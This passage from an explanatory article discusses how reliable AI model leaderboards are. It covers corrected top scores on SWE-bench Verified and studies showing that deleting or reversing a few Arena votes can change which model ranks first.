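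The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, with 173 models. Two models shared the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. That 0.9-percentage-point reduction is larger than 7 of the 13 improvements that set a new top score in 2025. Thirteen models were in the leading tier, a group whose rank intervals all share at least one place. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

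Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The rank intervals are less reliable than the corrected scores because each contains 80% of the ranks that a model received in the resamples, which is not the same as covering its true rank 80% of the time.

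This procedure assumes that tasks are drawn independently and that every model attempts every task, so it does not carry over directly to an arena. The zoom correction suits an arena better because it needs only a bound on the error in each score, though that bound must account for adaptive sampling.

### When two votes decide first place

Another way to test a ranking is to find how few votes need to be deleted to change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that deleting 2 of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) changed which model came first. Both votes recorded losses by one GPT-4 version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, and deleting them moved that version ahead of another GPT-4 version.

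Huang and colleagues use a formula to approximate each vote's effect on the gap between two scores, because trying every possible pair of votes would take too long. They then delete the votes with the largest effects and refit the model. The refit confirms every reported change, though the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would produce the same change.

This does not show that the confidence intervals were wrong. Huang and colleagues also deleted 1% of the votes at random, a hundred times, and the top model stayed first in 77% of the runs. When they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97%. Randomly deleting 1% of the votes typically moves the gap between two scores by a tenth of its standard error. Since this reversed the order 23% of the time, the gap must have been only about 7% of its standard error, and the 0.1% figure implies much the same. Any reasonable interval would have treated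 the two models as tied, so the votes never supported the raw rank that the deletion changed.

Worst-case deletion can also reverse a well-supported lead, because it measures something other than sampling error. Suppose two models each have n votes from even matches against opponents of known strength. Deleting one vote that favours the leader shifts the gap by 0.5 / (n/4) = 2/n in log-odds. Deleting k such votes shifts it by 2k/n, because the shifts all go in the same direction. If k is 1% of the two models' 2n votes, the shift is 0.04, or about 7 Elo points, however large n is.

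Deleting the 1% of votes that most help the leader can therefore erase a 7-point lead, however many votes are collected. At 30,000 votes per model, a test planned in advance can distinguish that lead from zero, yet deleting the 600 most helpful of the two models' 60,000 votes erases it. Chance would almost never remove 600 votes that all favoured the same model. The interval accounts for random sampling error, and its coverage does not depend on whether an analyst could erase the lead by choosing which votes to delete. The deletion test shows that voters are nearly evenly divided between the models, which more votes will not change.

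The test is still useful if the influential votes have something in common, such as coming from one group of users whose votes do not represent the rest. Unlike sampling theory, the deletion test does not assume that the votes are representative. But an operator shouldn't delete votes simply because they are upsets. Weak models sometimes beat strong ones, and removing those results would bias the scores in favour of the strong models.

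Intervals reduce the fragility but don't remove it. When Huang and colleagues applied the test to the old interval-based rank, deleting 29 votes was enough to change the set of models in first place. The percentages also exaggerate the effect because they count all the votes on the platform. With 64 models, an average model in these data had about 1,800 votes, and only votes involving the models being compared have much influence on the gap. The most robust of the language-model rankings was MT-bench, in which expert judges compared six models on 80 prepared questions. Changing its leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes.

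Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to added and reversed votes. On the same Arena data, their search changed the top model with five deletions or three reversals. They also set a stricter goal for neighbouring models, lifting the lower one until its whole interval was above the other's. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place, this raised the number of deletions from 2 to 19. Across seven datasets, including basketball and tennis results, the stricter goal took about 13 times as many changes on average. Reversing 30 well-chosen votes changed the overall order slightly, and reversing 30 random ones barely changed it.

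Vote manipulation is a separate threat. Someone who votes to influence the ranking can easily reorder models with close scores, and no confidence interval accounts for this.

Deleting a whole model had a much larger effect than deleting a few votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Arena data, along with its 6% of the votes, 28 of the other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Five of the top ten places went to different models. LMArena avoids this disruption by keeping the old votes of retired models in the fit.
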